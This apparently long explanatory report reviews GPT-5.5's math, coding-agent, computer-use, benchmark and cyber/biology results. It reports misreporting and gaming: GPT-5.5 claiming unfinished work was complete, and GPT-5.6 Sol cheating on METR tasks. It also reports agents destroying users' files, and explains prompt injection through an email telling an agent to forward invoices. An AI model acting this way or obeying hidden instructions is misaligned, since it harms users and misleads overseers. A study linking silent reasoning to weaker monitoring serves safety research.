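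The released model was also useful for this kind of checking. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes Trellis, a system in which GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort translated a new paper on Ramsey numbers into Lean. The researchers specified five of the paper's theorems, and Trellis produced valid proofs of all five without further intervention.

That paper, by the mathematician Domagoj Bradač, addressed the growth rate that OpenAI's proof had left open. In April, the known bounds put the growth of R(6, *ℓ*) between about *ℓ*^3.5 and *ℓ*^5. Bradač raised the lower bound to about *ℓ*^4. An internal OpenAI model then improved the method, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*, and the lower bound now matches the upper one except for logarithmic factors.

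AI has since solved much better-known problems. In May, an OpenAI model settled the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have been published in the field's top journal if human mathematicians had written it. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the prompt, which told the model not to give up. In August, OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems with proofs in Lean (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

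Success on chosen problems can make a model look more dependable than it is. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in April. LLM Reference lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% on the corrected version, in a run that Epoch AI started on September 29. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August and gave each model $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%).

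## What could GPT-5.5 do as a coding and computer-use agent?

GPT-5.5 could write and test software, and operate other programs through the screen, with little supervision. It completed 73% of a private set of OpenAI coding tasks that would typically take a person about 20 hours each, and it did slightly better than people on a test of desktop work. Both results were modest improvements on GPT-5.4's. Compared with GPT-5.4, it was much better at undoing its own changes but easier to mislead with instructions hidden in connected services. It still often failed to protect the user's work.

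### The end of the separate Codex models

Until March 2026, OpenAI had separate models for programming. GPT-5.2-Codex, from December 2025, was a version of the general model GPT-5.2 further optimized for coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025) lists improvements in long sessions, large code rewrites, cybersecurity and work on Windows.

The two lines began to merge in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, which combined the coding skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) presented it as progress toward "a single, general-purpose agent". But it was still a specialist model, and according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI did not intend it for conversation. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model stayed on GPT-5.2.

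GPT-5.4 completed the merger on March 5. *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes it as OpenAI's first main reasoning model with the coding ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, and its first general-purpose model with built-in computer use. OpenAI said the name reflected this jump and would make it easier to choose a model in Codex. It also said that combining coding with office work and computer use matters most on long tasks. Repairing an online shop, for instance, can involve reading a complaint, changing the code and clicking through the checkout to test the fix.

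GPT-5.5 continued this merged line. Within two days of its release, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, confirmed that there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex. He said the merger happened with GPT-5.4 and that GPT-5.5 brought further gains in coding and computer use (quoted in Willison, 2026). The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* wrongly ties the merger to GPT-5.5, but the article correctly identifies GPT-5.3-Codex as the last separate coding model.

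The merger may have slightly lowered performance on command-line tasks at first. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests these tasks, the general model GPT-5.4 completed about two fewer than the specialist GPT-5.3-Codex, but GPT-5.5 later beat both. On GDPval, which tests professional work, GPT-5.4 already scored far higher than GPT-5.3-Codex, at 83.0% compared with 70.9%.

### A coding task, step by step

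Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the model and the Codex harness work together. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a bug in the part of a program that handles logins. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. Codex assembles a prompt. It contains the tools the model can use, the folders it can change, the rules for asking permission, any instructions the user has saved, and the request itself.
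2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a command, such as one that prints a file. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model has read the relevant files.
3. The model can write down a list of steps with a planning tool and update it as the work goes on.
4. The model has Codex run the project's existing tests to find out which ones fail.
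5. The model edits the code, and Codex runs the tests again.
6. Codex runs a linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes. If the linter reports an error, the model corrects it and has Codex repeat the tests.
7. The model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool. This ends the turn.

In this cycle, only the tests and the linter independently check that the bug is gone. On a project with poor tests, the agent can finish with every test passing and the bug still there.

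A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. This makes very long jobs possible, but the model may lose details from early in the session.

OpenAI published several examples from people who tried GPT-5.5 before its release. Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath, used it to merge hundreds of changes into a main version of the code that had also changed substantially. The model succeeded on the first attempt, in about 20 minutes. Another engineer asked it to redesign the comment system in a text editor and came back to a nearly complete series of 12 code changes. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań, used one prompt to get a working app that draws the intersection of two curved surfaces, which took 11 minutes. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show what the model could do on a good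 run but not how often it succeeded.

### Operating a computer through the screen

Many programs have no API, so an agent has to use them as a person would. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, explains the process. To add an event to an online calendar, for example, the steps would be:

1. The developer's software sends the task to the model, which usually asks for a screenshot first.
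2. From the screenshot, the model works out where the right button is. It returns a list of actions, such as a click at certain coordinates followed by typing the name of the event.
3. The developer's software carries out the actions in order.
4. The software takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which checks whether the event has appeared and tries again if it hasn't.
5. The process ends when the model returns no more actions.

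Sending several actions at once saves time, but if the first click misses, the typing that follows can end up in the wrong place. The model can also write short scripts that control a browser directly. OpenAI recommends this for work that involves repetition or conditions, such as checking the same field on 200 pages.

Screenshot resolution makes a large difference. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 64.7% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work. The same model scored 74.0% after OpenAI added a setting that kept images at their original resolution. Developers who shrink screenshots to save tokens also have to convert the model's coordinates back to the real screen's size, or the clicks will miss.

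Some of what Codex users could do in late April came from the app rather than from GPT-5.5. A week before the model's release, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex could use the programs on a Mac with its own cursor while the owner kept working. Several agents could do this in parallel. Codex could also schedule work for itself and automatically resume a task over days or weeks.

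### How well did it do on agent tests?

In its launch table, OpenAI labels three tests as internal: Expert-SWE, a set of investment-banking tasks and a set of hacking challenges. OSWorld-Verified and Toolathlon are not private to OpenAI, and the table includes a rival's results on each.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-SWE (private) | Complete long software jobs | 73.1% | 68.5% | – |
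| Investment-banking modeling (private) | Build a junior analyst's spreadsheets | 88.5% | 87.3% | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 78.7% | 75.0% | 78.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Toolathlon | Complete tasks with several real tools | 55.6% | 54.6% | 48.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

OpenAI estimates that the median Expert-SWE task would take a person 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed 73% of the tasks, failing about 15% fewer than GPT-5.4, and used fewer tokens. The 73% covers tasks of all lengths, so it isn't the model's chance of completing a 20-hour job. GPT-5.5 probably did better on the shorter half of the tasks, which would put its success rate on the longer half below 73%. The 20-hour estimate is for a person and doesn't show how long the model ran.

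On OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5.5 scored above the 72.4% that OpenAI gives for people, but it still failed more than one task in five. Its lead over Opus 4.7 is too small to matter on a test where changing the image resolution moved another model's score by nine points. GPT-5.5 also beat GPT-5.4, but probably not because it understands images better, since both scored 81.2% without tools on MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding.

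A typical Toolathlon task is to read emails, download students' assignments from them, upload and grade the work, and record the results in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 completed just over half of Toolathlon's tasks, barely more than GPT-5.4.

Most of OpenAI's recent progress in this area came before GPT-5.5. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the OSWorld-Verified score rose by about 28 points and the Toolathlon score by more than 8. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the scores rose by 3.7 points and 1 point.

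GPT-5.5 may have improved on GPT-5.4 partly by needing less careful prompts. On the customer-service test τ²-Bench Telecom, OpenAI reported 98.0% for GPT-5.5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4 with the test's original prompts. In March it had reported 98.9% for GPT-5.4, presumably with adjusted prompts. A company that had already tuned its prompts for GPT-5.4 might therefore have gained little by switching.

### OpenAI's own use of Codex

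OpenAI said more than 85% of its staff used Codex every week, in departments from engineering to finance. That figure doesn't measure how much work Codex did for them.

OpenAI's finance team used Codex to review 24,771 K-1s, the US tax forms that report an investor's share of a partnership's income. The forms totaled 71,637 pages. OpenAI said the workflow excluded personal information and the team finished two weeks sooner than the year before.

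OpenAI is describing its own product here, and it did not report how many forms Codex misread or how much staff checked by hand. A 1% error rate would mean about 250 wrong forms. The comparison with the previous year also doesn't separate the effect of Codex from other changes in the team's work. OpenAI did not say that the finance team used GPT-5.5, so an earlier model may have done some or all of the review.

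OpenAI said its communications team used GPT-5.5 in Codex to analyze six months of invitations for staff to speak at events and to build a system for scoring their risk. An automated agent could then handle the low-risk invitations, while people reviewed the others. In a third example, a sales employee saved five to ten hours a week by automating business reports, but OpenAI did not say which model the employee used.

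### Leaving the agent unattended

Someone who leaves an agent to work alone needs to know what it will do when something unexpected happens. OpenAI tested this with its own evaluations, on which 1.00 is a perfect score:

| Behavior | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding destructive actions | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cleanly undoing its own changes | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserving the user's work | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
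| Asking before financial transactions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asking before high-stakes messages | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Asking before other risky steps | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Resisting instructions hidden in connected tools | – | 0.998 | 0.963 |

#### Protecting files

The first test grew out of a problem OpenAI had noticed in its Codex models. A simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to permanently delete files, and the models were more likely to attempt something destructive when the user had edited files during the session. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked. The model earned a reward if it left those edits alone.

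GPT-5.5 had the best score on this test, 0.90, but it still failed about one case in ten.

The next two rows come from a harder test, in which the agent has to remove only its own changes after a long session where the user has also changed files. GPT-5.3-Codex failed almost completely, even though it did well at avoiding destructive actions in the first test, so a good score there is a poor guide to this kind of task.

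GPT-5.5 improved mostly at finding its own changes. OpenAI doesn't define the two measures precisely, but a perfect reversion presumably also requires leaving the user's work intact. On that reading, when GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work, it fully undid its own changes about a third of the time (0.18 / 0.53), compared with about nine times out of ten for GPT-5.5 (0.52 / 0.57). GPT-5.5 was hardly better at preserving the user's work, failing in 43% of cases. In a separate test on its staff's coding sessions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own.

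These sessions were deliberately difficult, so everyday failure rates were probably much lower. But a failure can do serious damage, because a user who is away from the desk may not notice the loss until much later. Users can protect their work by saving a copy of the project where the agent can't reach it, rather than relying on the agent to undo a failed job.

#### Asking for permission

OpenAI's guide advises developers to have the model ask the user immediately before it deletes data, installs software, sends a message or makes a payment. The user should take over for the last step of changing a password. The model can log in to a website or upload a file without asking again if the original request clearly allowed it.

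GPT-5.5 did this reliably for payments. The score of 0.94 for other risky steps is less reassuring over a long session. If it means that the model asked 94% of the time, and each step is independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten such steps is:

1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 46%

Even when a model is right to ask the user a question, it has to wait for an answer, so someone who leaves it running overnight may come back to an unfinished job. Developers could change the rules for when GPT-5.5 asked. Looser rules would reduce interruptions but also give users fewer chances to prevent a mistake.

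#### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read while working, such as an email or a web page. An email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. OpenAI tested known attacks of this kind on connectors, which link a model to outside services.

GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.998 to 0.963, slightly below GPT-5.2's 0.971. Failures rose from about 2 to 37 per 1,000 attacks, roughly 18 times as many. OpenAI did not explain the drop in the system card.

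Even the higher score was weak evidence of safety against new attacks. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that its prompt injection tests used examples from the same data as the model's training. A real attacker can invent new wording and try many times.

GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a different form of the same problem. NeuralTrust, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, points out that the model scored a perfect 1.000 on attacks through connectors but 0.910 on a harder test involving search and function calls.

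#### What the sandbox covers

By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and allows changes only in the current project's folder. This protects the rest of the computer but leaves gaps in the two areas where GPT-5.5 was weakest. The agent can still change the user's unfinished work, which is usually in the project folder. Bolin also explains that the sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

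The risk of using GPT-5.5 as an agent depended heavily on what the user gave it access to. An agent fixing bugs in a spare copy of a project, with good tests and no network access, could do little lasting damage, but one with access to the user's email and payment accounts could do much more. OpenAI advises developers to keep a person involved in purchases, the use of logged-in accounts and anything hard to reverse.

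## What did reviewers and outside evaluators find?

Most reviewers thought GPT-5.5 was a clear improvement on GPT-5.4, and several who had relied on Claude began using both. Reviewers trusted it most with well-defined problems. Their main complaints were that it took instructions too literally and was weaker at design. In outside rankings, GPT-5.5 led on abstract puzzles and on averages of many benchmarks, but it finished behind several Claude models when people voted for the answer they preferred.

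Many of the first reviews came from people with early access, including the programmer Simon Willison, the academic Ethan Mollick and the research firm SemiAnalysis, who all disclosed it. Every, a company that publishes newsletters and makes AI apps, had test results ready on launch day, so it presumably had early access too. Early access gave reviewers time for longer tests, but it also gave OpenAI some control over who reviewed the model first. Mollick wrote that he takes no money from AI companies and that OpenAI had not seen his review in advance.

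### Every's test of a senior engineer's work

*Vibe Check* (Every, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5's best run scored 62.5 out of 100 on Every's new Senior Engineer Benchmark. Opus 4.7 scored in the low 30s, and human senior engineers scored in the high 80s and low 90s. GPT-5.5 did best when it followed a plan that Opus 4.7 had written.

The benchmark is one large task. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), a later page on the method, explains that the models had to rewrite part of Proof, a document editor that kept crashing when people worked on the same text. Several parts of the program could change what counted as the current version of a document. A good rewrite would give one of them authority over the current version, send every change through it and delete the rest.

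Each model started from the same copy of the code and the same opening prompt, which asked for a plan from first principles. Every barred the models from the web and GitHub so that they could not find the fixes people had made later. Graders then scored the work in six categories:

| What the graders looked for | Maximum | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear central rule and a good plan | 20 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
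| A smaller, simpler system | 25 | 20 | 2 |
| Every kind of change goes through the new system | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| No leftovers from the old system | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| Evidence that everything still works and old faults stay fixed | 25 | 7 | 10 |
| Documents survive restarts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **62.5** | **33.5** |

The totals are more reliable than the rows because Every reconstructed the breakdown afterward to fit the totals. If the rows are roughly right, GPT-5.5 led mainly because it removed far more of the old code. It did worse than Opus 4.7 at showing that the new version worked, which is a serious weakness when people depend on the software.

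The 62.5 is a joint score for two models, because GPT-5.5 worked from a plan written by Opus 4.7. Without the points for planning, GPT-5.5 still led 46 to 21 out of a possible 80, but a good plan probably made the building easier too. Every did not publish a score for GPT-5.5 working from its own plan.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Every lists one selected run per model, and the follow-up instructions differed. GPT-5.5's operator had to challenge it twice after it reported unfinished work as complete, and Opus 4.7 also needed close supervision. Two AI graders gave Opus 4.7's run 29 and 38 points, differing by much less than the 29-point gap between the models. The human results come from only two rewrites, scored 89 and 96, which Every also used to calibrate the scoring. GPT-5.5 clearly produced the better rewrite, but one run on one program is weak evidence about other projects.

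### Literal, but good at hard problems

*The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes several weeks of testing at SemiAnalysis, where nearly all the engineers had previously used only Claude for coding. After trying GPT-5.5 in Codex, most of them alternated between the two. The firm found that Claude was better at planning and GPT-5.5 was better at solving the problem.

In one test, the firm asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to build a dashboard from a complicated spreadsheet, with an existing dashboard as an example. Opus copied the example's homepage and GPT-5.5 left it out, but GPT-5.5's data was much more accurate. Opus invented many of its numbers and put Nvidia's chips in charts about Google's chips. Some engineers therefore had Claude plan and start a new project, then switched to Codex for hard problems and bugs. Others found GPT-5.5 too cautious about changing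 code, and learned to check its work whenever it described a change as a "narrow fix".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly used GPT-5.5 when he could specify the task and wanted the right answer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 when he was unsure what he wanted or wanted to talk something through. Before GPT-5.5, he had not considered any other company's model competitive with Claude since Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, except on narrow tasks such as web search.

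He also collected dozens of reactions from other users. Most were positive, but even many of those included complaints that the model was lazy or missed what the user meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agreed that it was still mediocre at inferring intent. Several users said it used up their subscription allowance faster than GPT-5.4, as expected from the lower message limits. These users chose to post, so their reactions are better evidence of what the problems were than of how often they occurred.

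GPT-5.5 follows instructions literally, which suits users who know exactly what to ask for. Willison, who had preview access, called it "fast, effective and highly capable" and said it built exactly what he requested. He usually tests models informally by asking for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. In *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API* (Willison, 2026), he got a mangled bird and a faulty bicycle at the default effort setting, and said he had seen better from GPT-5.4. The drawing was much better at the xhigh setting, but it took almost four minutes and used 9,322 reasoning tokens instead of 39. Two reviewers could therefore form quite different opinions of GPT-5.5 by using different settings.

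### Design, research and fiction

Every's five reviewers disagreed about whether to switch to GPT-5.5. Dan Shipper, the chief executive, and Naveen Naidu, who uses Codex heavily, made it their default for most work. Katie Parrott moved her writing to it because its drafts had a clearer structure and were easier to revise, though she still noticed overly smooth transitions. Mike Taylor trusted it more for dashboards and ordinary consulting documents but kept Opus 4.7 as his main model, especially for presentations and sharp copy. Kieran Klaassen was impressed by its engineering but disappointed by its product design, where good details often didn't fit together.

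Mollick's tests were more open-ended. In *Sign of the future*, on One Useful Thing, he asked a range of models for a 3D simulation of a harbor town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD. Only GPT-5.5 Pro modeled a town that evolved, while the others replaced old buildings with new ones. GPT-5.5 Pro took 20 minutes, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Mollick then gave GPT-5.5 hundreds of files from his old research on crowdfunding and asked it to find a new hypothesis, test it and write an academic paper. This took four prompts, including one round of comments from GPT-5.5 Pro, and he edited none of the text. The cited literature and the statistics were real. He found the hypothesis rather dull and had standard concerns about whether the data could show cause and effect, but he would have been very happy with the paper if a second-year PhD student had written it.

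The model also wrote and illustrated a 101-page fantasy role-playing game from a single prompt. Mollick liked its setting and rules but found the prose tiring, with too many ornate sentences and characters who all spoke in the same clipped way. He calls this uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier". Mowshowitz noted that the review does not compare the model with Opus, so it is better evidence of progress over earlier OpenAI models than of a lead over Claude.

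### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one ARC test and 0.43% on another

The ARC Prize Foundation makes tests of abstract reasoning that depend as little as possible on knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's verified results for GPT-5.5:

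| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | 95.0% | $0.73 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| high | 94.5% | $0.56 | 83.3% | $1.45 |
| medium | 92.2% | $0.39 | 70.4% | $0.86 |
| low | 76.2% | $0.20 | 33% | $0.35 |

GPT-5.5's 85.0% was a record for ARC-AGI-2. The previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 84.6% at $13.62 per task, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. The difference in scores is negligible, but GPT-5.5 cost only about a seventh as much. The effort setting affected scores far more on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test. Moving from low to medium more than doubled the score, while moving from high to xhigh added less than two points.

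On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The test has 135 small interactive environments, similar to video games. Players get no instructions, so they have to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and use what they learn on later levels. At least two people without special training have solved each environment. The models got further than their scores might suggest. Opus 4.7, for example, cleared the first level of one public game but earned only 2.04% for it.

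ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings to find out what went wrong. Both models could usually see what a single action did but failed to use this to understand the game. In one game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirroring but kept considering other explanations, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and never settled on a plan. Opus 4.7 tended to commit quickly to a theory, often a wrong one. In the game it partly solved, it misunderstood what clicking did and passed the first level by luck, then failed the second because it kept the same theory. GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize studied that reasoning in separate runs that prompted the model to explain itself.

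An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives the model the evidence it needs, while in ARC-AGI-3 the model has to decide what evidence to collect. That probably explains much of the difference between the scores, but the test setup matters too. OpenAI later claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 when run with OpenAI's newest API and two extra settings. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every API customer can use, but not software designed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 might therefore have scored higher with other settings. GPT-5.5 and the model it was compared with both scored below half a percent, so their scores give little reason to call either one better.

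### Epoch's index and METR's missing measurement

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. This lets Epoch compare models that did not all take the same tests. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI lists these estimates, updated several months after the launch:

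| Model | Score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 143.6 | 141.6–146.2 |

GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 2.7 points, though their intervals overlap. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so the lead amounts to a little over two months of progress. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which cost six times as much per token. GPT-5.5 Pro held the record until June. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant was 15 points, much larger than that between GPT-5.5 and its rivals.

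METR expresses ability as a time horizon, based on how long tasks take a human expert. It has models attempt more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

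As of August 2026, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 among the recent models without one. METR does not explain individual omissions, but it says it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. It also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a robust figure, largely because that model cheated on the tasks so often.

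### What could it do without writing out its reasoning?

A June 2026 study measured a different kind of time horizon by making models answer without writing any intermediate working. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes.

This horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. Until GPT-4, the horizons METR measured for models that could write out their reasoning grew at a similar rate, but since then they have grown about twice as fast. Most of the recent progress on long tasks therefore seems to depend on written reasoning, which people can at least try to check.

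The researchers studied this for safety reasons. Developers read a model's written reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch harmful plans before the model acts on them. This check works less well if the model can do the necessary thinking without writing it down. Three minutes of human thought is enough to make a simple plan but far too little for a long software project. The three-minute figure is an average over many kinds of question, so GPT-5.5 could have done much better on some of them.

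GPT-5.5 led Claude on some other tests but trailed it on WeirdML, where models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Mowshowitz reports that, with reasoning off, Opus 4.7 scored 76.4%, GPT-5.5 67.1% and GPT-5.4 57.4%.

### Why voters preferred Claude

On Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to Elo. Arena added GPT-5.5 on April 27, at high effort instead of xhigh, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. That day the model ranked second in search, its best result, seventh in text and ninth in web development. Claude models held the top places in most categories.

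GPT-5.5's web development rating was still about 50 points above GPT-5.4's, which under the Elo formula implies a win rate of about 57% in direct comparisons between the two. Testing GPT-5.5 at high rather than xhigh effort probably lowered its rating only slightly, since the two settings' scores differed little on both ARC tests.

A more likely reason for the low ranks is that voters judge different qualities than most benchmarks measure. Voters can see whether an answer is clear or a web page looks good, but few will check an obscure fact or test a program thoroughly. The web development result fits Klaassen's complaint about design. Arena's prompts are also often short, which favors a model that guesses what the user wants. Votes can also be biased in ways unrelated to quality. In one type of comparison that Arena began counting in May, voters favored the answer on the left, and a model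 had an advantage if its own company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases.

Kan and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are distorted because companies publish the results that suit them and train their models to do well on popular tests. They write that Google budgeted at least $100 million in 2025 for science questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests on which Gemini beat GPT-5.5. SemiAnalysis ran its own selection of benchmarks on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 and found the two roughly even overall, but it used only parts of some tests and software that was not ideal for either model.

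A small change in the task can reverse a ranking. In Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, each model runs a simulated vending machine business. GPT-5.5 came third, behind Opus 4.7, but beat it in a version where the models compete with one another.

### Where the rankings agree

Reviewers and outside evaluators agreed most clearly that GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4. It scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index, Epoch's index, WeirdML, Vending-Bench 2 and Arena's web development ranking, which measure quite different things. On ZeroBench, a test of difficult questions about images, however, it was slightly more consistent but did not solve more of the questions. It answered 10% correctly in all five attempts, up from 8% for GPT-5.4, but got only 22% right at least once, compared with 23%.

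The rankings also consistently placed GPT-5.5 among the strongest models available to the public in April 2026. *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (Willison, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. GPT-5.5 seemed a better choice than Opus 4.7 when the user could state the problem fully and check the answer, but Opus 4.7 seemed better when the user wanted good design or help deciding what to ask for.

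## How capable was GPT-5.5 in cyberattacks and biology, and what safeguards did it have?

GPT-5.5 was one of the two strongest models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested on cyberattack tasks by the end of April 2026. It could sometimes take over a simulated company network that nobody was defending, but in OpenAI's tests it never completed an attack on well-protected software. In biology, it beat experts on some tests and fell short of them on others. OpenAI rated it High in both areas, the lower of the two levels at which the company's policy requires special safeguards.

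### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could contribute to harm on that scale. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High could amplify existing paths to severe harm, while one rated Critical could create new paths.

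| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
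| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

For biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what tools from 2021 could provide. A model can therefore count as High even if novices could get the same help from other AI models.

OpenAI can't release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and under the 2025 policy OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified them. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The ratings are OpenAI's judgments about its own products, so the outside tests below are especially useful.

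Neither High rating was new. ChatGPT Agent reached that level in biology in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity.

GPT-5.5 did not reach the High capability level in self-improvement. OpenAI tested it on 41 real bugs from the company's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Its median score was 50.5%, the highest so far but not significantly better than GPT-5.4's.

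### OpenAI's security tests

GPT-5.5 did too well on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges for them to measure further improvement. In these exercises, a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to plan an attack and link several steps together. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI attributed the improvement to GPT-5.5's persistence.

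OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the 93% pass rate doesn't mean that its attacks worked 93% of the time. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of them would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). Occasional success can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but on a real network the failed attempts could alert the defenders.

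The most important evidence for the rating came from VulnLMP, OpenAI's test of open-ended research on real, widely used software, including web browsers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a lot of computation and a harness that could pursue many leads in parallel over several days. Making a program crash counted only as a lead, since a crash may have no security consequences. For stronger evidence, the model had to produce a reproducible result that a separate checking system confirmed.

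GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws in well-protected programs and in some cases gained limited control over them. But it never produced a complete working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. OpenAI said the model searched widely enough but was poor at deciding which leads to pursue and how to develop them.

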